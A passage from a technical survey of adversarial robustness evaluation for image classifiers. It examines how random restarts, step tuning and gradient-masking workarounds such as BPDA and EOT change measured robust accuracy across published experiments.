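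The final points of the PGD runs were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two final points, the loss dipped by a constant factor but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface therefore had many separate peaks of similar height, with fairly high loss between them. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so PGD had reached places that a first step from the image would have moved away from.

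If these images are typical, local maxima are common but barely hinder the attack, because almost any start leads to a peak about as high as the others. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly better maxima than PGD. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared the restriction to first-order attacks with the restriction in cryptography to attackers with limited computing time.

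They also conceded that the experiment doesn't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. The restart formula gives an upper limit on p, the chance that a random start reaches such a maximum. If p were 0.00003, all 100,000 starts would miss it 5% of the time, so we can be 95% confident that p is smaller. If p were 0.00001, they would all miss it 37% of the time. In the example with R at 1, 100,000 starts would almost certainly miss the basin behind the ridge.

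A basin with such a small share of the volume can still be wide. In 784 dimensions, a cube with sides 98.5% as long as those of the allowed set fills only about 0.000007 of the set's volume, so 100,000 uniform starts would all miss it about half the time.

The small number of images is another limitation. If a tenth of all test images had a much better maximum that 100,000 starts would reveal, five images chosen at random would include none of them 59% of the time. Even if the share were 45%, five images would miss them all 5% of the time. More starts on the same images would not reduce this uncertainty.

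Attack runs with similar final losses can also have different outcomes. With two classes, the network misclassifies an image when the cross-entropy loss exceeds about 0.69. If the final losses range from 0.65 to 0.72, the runs above that threshold succeed and the others fail. This may be why the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network fell by almost three percentage points when they used 20 starts instead of one.

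### How far the conjecture reaches

The conjecture compares PGD only with other gradient attacks, so it doesn't imply that PGD finds the best adversarial example. Later descriptions sometimes omit this distinction. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says that Mądry and colleagues believe PGD can find the worst-case perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues' own experiments include a case where an attack without gradients did much better. They took an MNIST network trained against L-infinity perturbations and attacked it under the L2 norm. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change which digit a person sees. An attack that uses only the network's decisions showed that the network was far less robust than PGD had indicated. They suspected that the network had learned to apply thresholds to its input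 pixels, which masked the gradient. This case doesn't contradict their conjecture, because the better attack wasn't first-order, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to first-order methods.

*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) provides a closer test. Its method adds information about which ReLUs are on or off to gradient descent. On a small MNIST network, adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate from 96.78% to 4.92%, but the new method succeeded on 27.93% of inputs against the trained network, so PGD had missed most of the vulnerable ones. This doesn't strictly contradict a conjecture about attacks that use only the input gradient, because the new method also uses the ReLU states. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting points from that of the search rule, so many more PGD starts might have closed part of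 the gap.

### Examples close to the limit of the budget

Tjeng and colleagues could relate p to the minimum distortion because their verifier had computed its exact value for each image. PGD with a random start finds an adversarial example exactly when the start lies in the basin of one, so its success rate on an image equals p for that image. Estimating each p well would have required many starts per image, so they grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion, in steps of 0.01, and measured the fraction of images in each group for which a single random start succeeded.

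On the four digit classifiers in the fixed-budget comparison, PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached the budget.

They had expected a decline because they thought that when an adversarial example is close, more of the allowed set is adversarial and the basins are therefore larger. But the share of adversarial points is a poor guide to basin size. If the margin is linear and depends equally on 784 pixels, almost no random point in the allowed set is adversarial, even when the minimum distortion is half the budget. PGD still succeeds from every start because the whole set is one basin.

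Another possible reason is that a mistake can make an attack fail when the budget is tight. This happens in the 20-pixel example from the section on geometry, where each pixel keeps moving in the direction it started and brightening lowers the margin more than darkening. The minimum distortion is 0.0992, and the table shows the results at different budgets.

| Budget | Minimum distortion as a share of the budget | Most pixels that can go the wrong way | Share of starts that succeed | Restarts for a 95% chance |
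|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 0 | 0.0001% | 3.1 million |
| 0.11 | 90% | 5 | 2.1% | 144 |
| 0.12 | 83% | 10 | 59% | 4 |
| 0.13 | 76% | 14 | 98% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 66% | 20 | 100% | 1 |

The network and its local optima are the same in every row. At a budget of 0.15, the attack succeeds even if every pixel moves the wrong way, so the local optima do no harm and restarts add nothing. At 0.10, a single pixel moving the wrong way makes the attack fail, and restarts add almost nothing. Restarts help most in the middle of the table, where one start often fails but a few more are enough.

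Tjeng and colleagues also found that, among images with the same minimum distortion, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained and attacked at larger budgets, as long as the distortion was well below both budgets. The example doesn't explain this, because in the table a larger budget makes the attack easier. Their result probably comes from differences between the trained networks, or from starts that land farther from the image when the allowed set is larger.

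Tjeng and colleagues' measurements also aren't enough to work out how much restarts would have helped. If one start succeeds on 60% of a group of images, each start could have a 60% chance of success on every image, and three starts would then succeed on about 94% of them. Alternatively, every start could succeed on the same 60% of images and fail on the rest, in which case more starts wouldn't help.

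The decline did lead them to warn that a designer could train a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

### Why a plateau can mislead

Evaluators often add restarts until robust accuracy stops falling. This is a reasonable check if p is similar for all vulnerable images, but it can fail badly if a minority have a very small p. Suppose p is 0.5 for 90% of the vulnerable images and 0.0001 for the other 10%. The formula gives these results:

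| Restarts | Vulnerable images found | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 96.3% | 3.7% |

Going from 10 restarts to 100 raises the share of vulnerable images found by only about 0.2 percentage points, and nearly 10% remain undetected. If half of a 1,000-image test set is vulnerable, the 90 extra restarts find about one more image and still miss about 50. The share rises again only after thousands of restarts, when the attack begins to succeed on images in the second group.

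A plateau between 10 and 100 restarts is evidence that few images have a p near 0.025, because such an image has a 70% chance of withstanding the first 10 starts and then succumbing to one of the next 90. The plateau gives almost no information about how many images have a p of 0.0001, since 100 starts find only 1% of them.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports such a curve, with robust accuracy only about 0.2 percentage points lower after 20 restarts than after 5. If the images found by the additional restarts each had a probability p of 0.1 of being found by any one restart, such images would have to make up about 0.4% of the test set to explain the drop. If p were 0.001, they would have to make up about 13%, and the 20 restarts would miss nearly all of them. An evaluator can't tell from the curve alone which case is closer to the truth.

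Despite this ambiguity, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) cites stable accuracy over several restarts as a sign that its defence doesn't mask gradients.

Many evaluations use far too few restarts for a plateau to mean much. Durgule (2026) used three, which would on average miss 12.5% of images with a p of 0.5 and 73% of those with a p of 0.1. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) ran an attack with 3,000 restarts on MNIST, and the attack consistently beat the best earlier one only after 1,000 restarts.

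Some images have a very small p on trained networks. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which searches for adversarial examples by choosing which ReLUs are on or off instead of moving through the pixels. It rules out combinations of states as a verifier does and concentrates on those with the lowest bounds on the margin. It also collects near misses from PGD and searches among similar activation patterns.

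The researchers tested BaB-Attack on inputs that no verifier could prove robust and that had withstood both AutoAttack and 500 restarts of PGD with 1,000 steps each, according to Zhang's slides for a talk on the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of them. If each random start had more than a 0.6% chance of leading PGD to an adversarial example, an image would withstand 500 starts less than 5% of the time, so the chance was probably smaller than that for most of these images. Because the researchers selected the inputs for their difficulty, the result doesn't show how common such images are in an ordinary test set.

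## How much do restarts change measured robustness?

Restarts have lowered measured robust accuracy by from a fraction of a percentage point to 34 points. Evaluators often change the number of steps or the step size at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of a drop came from the restarts. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tuned the attack before adding restarts, so their figures show the two effects separately.

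### Tuned settings, then 10,000 starts

They tested three defences that Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow had proposed earlier that year. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of non-adversarial images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both take little compute because they add random noise to the training images instead of generating adversarial examples. Adversarial logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version, and its designers mainly recommended combining it with adversarial training.

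For MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with each defence and attacked 1,000 test images under an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The default PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.01. After searching over step sizes and step counts, they switched to 200 steps of 0.196. They then ran the tuned attack from 10,000 random starts and counted an image as robust only if no run succeeded.

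| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Default PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

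On the logit-squeezed network, tuning the attack lowered robust accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. With clean logit pairing, tuning lowered it by 33.3 points and restarts by another 25.0. With only one of these improvements to the attack, the networks would have looked moderately robust, although nearly every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

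The default attack is weak partly because it can't move pixels far enough. In 40 steps of 0.01, a pixel can move by at most 0.4, but the budget allows a range up to 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other. The tuned attack can cross the whole range in four steps, and its long steps can also carry it over a dip in the loss. The search changed the step size and the number of steps together, so the table doesn't show which mattered more.

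Restarts lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network by only 4.7 points, but this understates how often a single run failed. The strongest attack broke 10.9% of the test images that the network had classified correctly without an attack. One tuned run broke 6.2%, so it missed 43% of the images that the strongest attack broke. A single run missed 36% for logit squeezing and 26% for clean logit pairing, so it was no more reliable on the adversarially trained network than on the other two. Restarts lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less because it had far fewer vulnerable images.

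Restarts also changed the ranking of two defences. With one tuned run, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training appeared to improve robust accuracy by 1.1 points. After 10,000 starts, the network with both was 2.3 points behind the one with adversarial training alone. That difference is 23 images out of 1,000, so chance may account for some of it. But it shows that testing two defences with the same small number of restarts may still rank them wrongly, because the attack may need more starts against one than the other.

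These results come from networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained themselves, because Kannan and colleagues had not released their clean logit pairing or logit squeezing networks.

### Images that only a few starts can break

To see how much the starting point matters, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for individual images on the MNIST network with clean logit pairing. They marked a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 (−ln 0.1) on the plots. Above this threshold, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability, and the network misclassifies the image. For some images, the loss exceeded the threshold only from certain starting points.

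A loss above the threshold guarantees success, but an attack can also succeed with a loss as low as 0.80, as in the three-class example in the first section. The plots may therefore make success look rarer than it was.

Mosbach and colleagues give the robust accuracy for one start and for 10,000, but not for numbers in between, so we can't tell how many starts were needed. On the logit-squeezed network, one run broke 64% of the images known to be vulnerable. If any one start had the same 64% chance of breaking each of those images, then by the restart formula from the previous section, five starts would have found over 99% of them, and the other 9,995 would have added almost nothing. The loss plots for the closely related network suggest that the chance varied widely between images, so some images probably needed many more starts. Even 10,000 starts have only about a 10% chance of breaking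 an image on which one start in 100,000 succeeds, so the final robust accuracy of 5.0% may still be too high.

Plots of the loss surface were a less reliable guide to robustness. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions through an image. With clean logit pairing, the surface on MNIST had many local maxima, consistent with the success of restarts. A network with adversarial logit pairing but no adversarial training had a local maximum at the original image, yet it classified 88.9% of images correctly after 10,000 starts. The full space has 784 dimensions, so a local maximum in a two-dimensional slice may not be a local maximum in the full space.

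### Smaller effects on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a 20-layer residual network and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget. The default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4/255, and the final evaluation used 100 random starts.

| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Default PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 100 starts |
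|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Most of the drop in accuracy here came from tuning. Tuning lowered the accuracy of the logit-squeezed network by 20.0 points, and restarts lowered it by another 5.3. On the adversarially trained network, tuning lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and restarts by another 0.9. Those 0.9 points correspond to nine images, and a single tuned run had already succeeded on more than 98% of the images known to be vulnerable.

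Several differences could explain why restarts mattered so much more on MNIST. The MNIST attack used 100 times as many starts, and its runs were half as long. The attack may also have been easier on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, nearly every CIFAR-10 image was vulnerable even on the adversarially trained network, and many probably had adversarial examples well within the budget. As the previous section showed, a single start usually succeeds on such images. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, only about one image in nine was vulnerable, and more of these images may have had adversarial examples only near the limit of the budget.

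The number of starts may matter less than it seems from these figures. Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network lost almost three points with only 20 starts, so the first few dozen starts may also have caused much of the 4.7-point drop here.

### Restarts and the choice of target

Restarts can lower measured accuracy by several points even after adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues also tested 50-layer residual networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. They trained one network entirely on adversarial examples aimed at the class the network considered least likely. When the test attack also aimed at the least likely class, 100 starts lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 21.8%. On a network trained on half adversarial and half unaltered images, accuracy fell from 22.6% to 13.3%.

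When the attack aimed at a random wrong class instead, the drops were only 3.2 and 4.1 points. The least likely class is generally harder to reach, so a run is less likely to recover from a bad starting point. The networks were also trained against attacks aimed at the least likely class, so they may have learned to resist those attacks in particular.

For the network trained only on adversarial examples, the choice of target mattered more than restarts. A single run aimed at a random class reduced its accuracy to 19.5%, compared with 21.8% after 100 runs aimed at the least likely class. An evaluator who saw only the second figure might have thought the restarts made the attack thorough, although a single run with a different target would have broken more images.

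Mosbach and colleagues also tested a Tiny ImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues and trained with adversarial logit pairing. Against random targets, its accuracy fell from 31.8% under default PGD to 10.0% under one tuned run, and using 100 starts lowered it further to 3.6%.

### A plateau at nine restarts

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, were more favourable about one of these defences, arguing that strong logit squeezing combined with Gaussian noise could compete with adversarial training. They tested the combination on a wide 28-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to nine random starts.

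| Starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.30% |
| 2 | 50.84% |
| 3 | 50.43% |
| 5 | 50.21% |
| 7 | 50.04% |
| 8 | 49.86% |
| 9 | 49.86% |

They concluded that accuracy "plateaus at 9 random restarts". The evidence for a plateau is one unchanged value, since accuracy still fell by 0.18 points between the seventh and eighth starts. Even when accuracy stays flat over many restarts, there may remain images that very few starts can break, as the previous section explained.

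Increasing the number of steps had a larger effect than adding restarts. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares logits, raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 reduced accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%, so the runs in the nine-start test had been too short. The researchers described the change as slight but acknowledged that the network was less robust to such strong attacks than an adversarially trained one.

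This plateau is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results of Mosbach and colleagues, who used a different network, twice the budget and runs of 400 steps instead of 20. Tuning the attack also reduced their logit-squeezed network's accuracy much more than restarts did. The two studies disagree more about whether the defence provides real robustness than about restarts, and this is hard to settle because their budgets differ.

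The closest match between the two papers is on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network with nominally the same squeezing strength and noise level as Mosbach and colleagues, and tested it at the same budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 72.4%. Mosbach and colleagues measured a similar 70.6% with their default attack, but then reduced it to 5.0%. The architectures differed, so Shafahi and colleagues' network might have resisted stronger attacks better, but a plateau on a CIFAR-10 network is no evidence that it would have.

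### More steps or more starts?

A longer run and an extra run compete for the same computing time. Suppose a run of n steps succeeds on an image with probability p(n). With N gradient computations, the attacker can afford N/n runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p(n))^(N/n)

Doubling the length of one run is therefore better than adding a second run when

p(2n) > 2p(n) − p(n)²

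If a 20-step run succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of two independent 20-step runs succeeds 51% of the time. A single 40-step run is better only if it succeeds more than 51% of the time. Once the runs have converged, more steps no longer raise the success rate, so a second start is better than a longer run whenever that rate is above 0% and below 100%.

For a fixed number of gradient computations, a moderate number of medium-length runs can work better than many short runs or a few long ones. Suppose no run succeeds in fewer than 100 steps, and each run of 100 or more steps has an independent 5% chance of success. With 2,000 gradient computations, 100 runs of 20 steps never succeed, 20 runs of 100 steps have a 64% chance of at least one success, and two runs of 1,000 steps have about a 10% chance.

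Measurements by Shafahi and colleagues allow a rough comparison of restarts and longer runs on a real network. With 40 gradient computations per image, adding a second 20-step start lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while doubling the length of a single run lowered it by 4.4. With 100, five starts lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and one 100-step run lowered it by 7.4. Some of the difference may come from the loss, because the restart test used cross-entropy and the test with more steps used the Carlini-Wagner loss. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only another 1.4 points, so several 100-step starts might have been a better use of the same computation, but Shafahi and colleagues don't report an attack that combines long runs with restarts.

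The figures from Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that it is better to set up each run properly before repeating it. On the logit-squeezed MNIST network, using 200 gradient computations instead of 40, with longer steps, lowered accuracy by 31.6 points. A further drop of 34.0 points came with up to two million computations per image. On CIFAR-10, the first 400 computations lowered accuracy by far more than the next 39,600. A few extra starts might have achieved much of the later reduction, so they may have used more computation than necessary.

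Restarts can take less computation than the number of starts times the steps per start, because each new run needs to attack only the images that the network still classifies correctly. After one tuned run on MNIST, 390 of the 1,000 images remained for the logit-squeezed network and 927 for the adversarially trained one. The saving in computation is therefore smallest for robust networks, where few images can be skipped.

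Restarts can even weaken an attack when computation is strictly limited. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, five starts of Auto-PGD used up the queries that the attack needed to search smaller perturbation budgets. However, Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. They therefore favor evaluating with more computation, because a test under such a limit is a poor measure of what an attacker could do.

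A third use of the computation is to improve the direction of each step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs a layer keeps, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any one point is almost useless. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

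They then averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image before each of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack used two million gradient computations per image, as many as 10,000 starts of 200 steps.

Using the computation to estimate slopes more accurately helped much less against logit squeezing. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack by Uesato and colleagues that estimates slopes from random perturbations. With 8,192 perturbations in each of 200 steps, a single run reduced the logit-squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 5.0% for PGD with restarts. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the starting point was a major obstacle on the logit-squeezed network, while unreliable gradients were the obstacle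 in k-winners-take-all.

### Advice on the number of starts

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting at random offsets, which they say can reduce the distortion of an adversarial example by 10%, citing Carlini and Wagner. They advise trying random offsets at least once to check whether the results change, but don't consider them necessary in every run. They add that earlier work found it effective to use at least 10 starting points.

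Whether ten starts are enough for an image depends on how often a single start succeeds. If that rate is 26%, ten starts have a 95% chance of finding an adversarial example. If it is 1%, they have about a 10% chance.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that repetitions "can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more", but they didn't present an experiment to support the figure, and it isn't clear whether they meant percentage points. They were criticising the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, which used 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions. In the two tables by Mosbach and colleagues, restarts lowered accuracy by more than 10 points only for logit squeezing and clean logit pairing on MNIST.

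The two 10% figures measure different quantities. The effect of shorter distances on robust accuracy depends on how many images have distances just above the budget. If restarts shortened every measured distance by 10%, the result of a test with a budget of 0.10 would change only for images with measured distances between 0.10 and about 0.111, which could make up 1% or 30% of the test set.

This advice is consistent with the report, from the Reluplex experiment that began in 2017, that random steps did not help significantly. The attack in that experiment overshot the minimum distortion by about 12% on average, so a uniform reduction of 10% would have removed almost all of the excess, and the researchers would surely have noticed. The 10% figure therefore can't be typical of every network. But Carlini and colleagues say only that random offsets can achieve it, and their advice to test whether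 the results change allows for networks on which they don't.

These findings can all be true because the chance that a start lands in a better basin varies between networks. It can be large enough for a few starts to help, so small that thousands make no difference, or so close to 1 that the first run already succeeds. An evaluator can't infer this chance for one network from a result on another.

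Measured robustness also depends on how evaluators combine the runs. Carlini and colleagues advise taking the most damaging result for each image separately. If two runs each break 60% of a test set but succeed on partly different images, together they may break up to 100%. An evaluator who reported only the better run would still report 60% and conclude that the second start added nothing.

Repetition can also help for reasons unrelated to local optima. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a generative classifier for MNIST, which classifies an image by how well it can reconstruct it under each possible label. Random perturbations, repeated a few thousand times, brought its accuracy below 50%. This worked because the classifier itself is random. When given the same unaltered image repeatedly, it misclassified it 5–10% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, submitting one image 14 times is more likely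 than not to produce at least one mistake. Using more random samples inside the classifier would reduce this weakness without changing the network's loss surface.

### Measurements from 2025

In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested restarts on networks with a tropical final layer. For each class, this layer adds a set of weights to its inputs and subtracts the smallest sum from the largest. If the sums are 3, 1 and 0, the result is 3, and a small change to the 1 doesn't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero for most of the layer's inputs. A step that lowers the largest sum may also raise another above it, and the attack can then oscillate between the two.

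Researchers ran the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST networks, first from the original image and then from ten random points a short distance away, and kept the best result. They also tried a modified gradient descent that accounts for every sum close to the largest or smallest, similar to the threshold Carlini and Wagner used for the L-infinity norm.

| Network | Search rule | Success, one start | Success, ten starts |
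|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, ordinary final layer | Standard | 97% | 100% |
| LeNet5, tropical final layer | Standard | 61% | 73% |
| LeNet5, tropical final layer | Altered | 72% | 98% |
| Modified LeNet5, ordinary final layer | Standard | 97% | 100% |
| Modified LeNet5, tropical final layer | Standard | 42% | 59% |
| Modified LeNet5, tropical final layer | Altered | 63% | 87% |

Restarts helped more with a better search rule. On the tropical LeNet5, ten starts reduced the failure rate from 39% to 27% with standard descent, and from 28% to 2% with altered descent. The modified network showed the same pattern. Standard descent oscillates from almost any starting point, so restarts can't fully compensate.

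But the base attack seems to have been weak. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed distance limit, and Carlini and colleagues regard any failure of an unlimited attack as a sign of incorrect use. A 3% failure rate on ordinary networks therefore suggests that the single runs had not converged or had used poor settings. Some of the benefit of ten starts may come from the extra computation, and Grindstaff and colleagues don't compare ten starts with a single run ten times as long.

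On the ordinary LeNet5, the mean L2 distance also fell from 2.08 to 0.94, much more than the usual 10%. On the modified network with a tropical layer, it rose from 1.82 to 2.05 under standard descent, even though the attacker kept the best of ten results. This can happen if the average covers only successful attacks, because the extra successes may be on images that need larger changes.

In other recent experiments, restarts have little room to raise the attack success rate. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked vision transformers that subtract one attention map from another to suppress noise. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 1/255 succeeded on 85% of trials against a single-layer version, so restarts could have added at most 15 points. At 4/255, PGD and AutoAttack both had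 high success rates at every depth tested. The paper mainly compares architectures, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of restarts.

### The measurements side by side

The table below shows the effect of restarts with the other attack settings held fixed. An image counts as vulnerable if the network classified it correctly without an attack but at least one start made the network misclassify it. For the tropical networks, robust accuracy is the share of attacks that failed. The rows differ in budget, number of starts and quality of the base attack, so they can't be used to rank the defences. No row covers the strongest adversarially trained networks of recent years.

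| Network | Source | Starts | Robust accuracy | Drop in points | Vulnerable images missed by one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | Mosbach and colleagues | 1 → 10,000 | 39.0% → 5.0% | 34.0 | 36% |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | Mosbach and colleagues | 1 → 10,000 | 29.1% → 4.1% | 25.0 | 26% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | Mosbach and colleagues | 1 → 10,000 | 92.7% → 88.0% | 4.7 | 43% |
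| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, budget 16/255 | Mosbach and colleagues | 1 → 100 | 7.0% → 1.7% | 5.3 | 7% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, budget 16/255 | Mosbach and colleagues | 1 → 100 | 7.6% → 6.7% | 0.9 | 2% |
| Adversarial training, Tiny ImageNet, least likely target | Mosbach and colleagues | 1 → 100 | 27.8% → 21.8% | 6.0 | 31% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Shafahi and colleagues | 1 → 9 | 52.3% → 49.9% | 2.4 | 6% |
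| Tropical LeNet5, MNIST, standard descent | Grindstaff and colleagues | 1 → 10 | 39% → 27% | 12 | 16% |
| Tropical LeNet5, MNIST, altered descent | Grindstaff and colleagues | 1 → 10 | 28% → 2% | 26 | 27% |

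## When do restarts fail, and how can an evaluator tell?

A restart changes where the search begins, but not the gradients it follows or the loss it optimises. If the gradients or the loss are misleading throughout the allowed set, every run fails for the same reason. Restarts worked against logit squeezing because some starting points avoided the problem. Many other defences have no such starting points, or too few for random sampling to find.

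### Useless gradients and what replaces them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a major machine learning conference had accepted that year, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They distinguish three causes: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

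Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative or because of errors in computer arithmetic. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the value to 0.62 or 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the slope is zero. A random restart only moves the pixel to another value where the slope is also zero.

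The replacement is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. For level k out of l, the stand-in for thermometer encoding is

min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

At x = 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then zeros. The first six values rise with x, so the attack has a gradient to follow. If a defence only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. The attacker should use this stand-in only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

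On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), a network with thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy under its designers' attack and 0% under BPDA. The designers claimed 80% when they added adversarial training, but accuracy under BPDA was 30%, lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defence rescales the image to a random size and pads it at a random position. Each gradient reflects only one random choice, so a step that helps for that choice may do nothing for the next. A random restart only gives the attacker another noisy gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead averages the gradient over many random choices before each step. The rescaling defence's designers had dismissed an attack on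 a larger set of choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Against a defence that randomly switches off units, averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031.

Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next pass. The gradient is a product with one factor for each pass. If every factor is 0.5, the product after 150 passes is 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. If the factors are larger than 1, the product can become extremely large. Restarts rarely help because every starting point goes through the same chain of passes.

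The attacker can avoid the chain by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged. The attack then searches over z and computes gradients only through h and the classifier. BPDA can also work here, and it reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, the clean-up defence from the first section, from a claimed 46% to 9%. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version uses an imperfect search to find the replacement, and this altered the images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of MNIST images.

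### Failed optimisation in 2025

Gradient masking still makes some defences look robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to remove adversarial changes. One defence, based on the Hyperprior compression model, performed well against attacks that computed gradients through the compression, but its robust accuracy collapsed under BPDA and attacks that use no gradients. Defences based on two compression models that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks, so this kind of masking doesn't explain their robustness.

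Spiking neural networks have a similar problem. Their units either fire or don't, which makes the slope useless, so designers train them with a smooth substitute for it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that evaluators commonly reuse this substitute in the attack, which can give "a false sense of security". The remedy is to repeat the attack with several substitutes until one succeeds. This resembles restarting, except that each run follows a different gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) instead takes the gradient from a separate surrogate model, and exposes weaknesses that a direct attack may miss.

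A network can have masked gradients even without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a bubble on a ballot paper is marked or empty. One was a 20-layer residual network trained on clear examples of both. They ran PGD on 1,000 bubbles that this network classified correctly, and the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for every one. A linear classifier trained on the same images never had a zero gradient at that step.

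The cause was rounding, as in the overconfident CIFAR-10 model from the first section. With two classes and a margin of m, the probability of the wrong class is about e⁻ᵐ. Once m exceeds about 104, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The faster, less precise arithmetic on graphics processors does this at even smaller margins. A random start would help only if it lowered the margin enough to make the gradient nonzero, within a perturbation budget of only 0.031.

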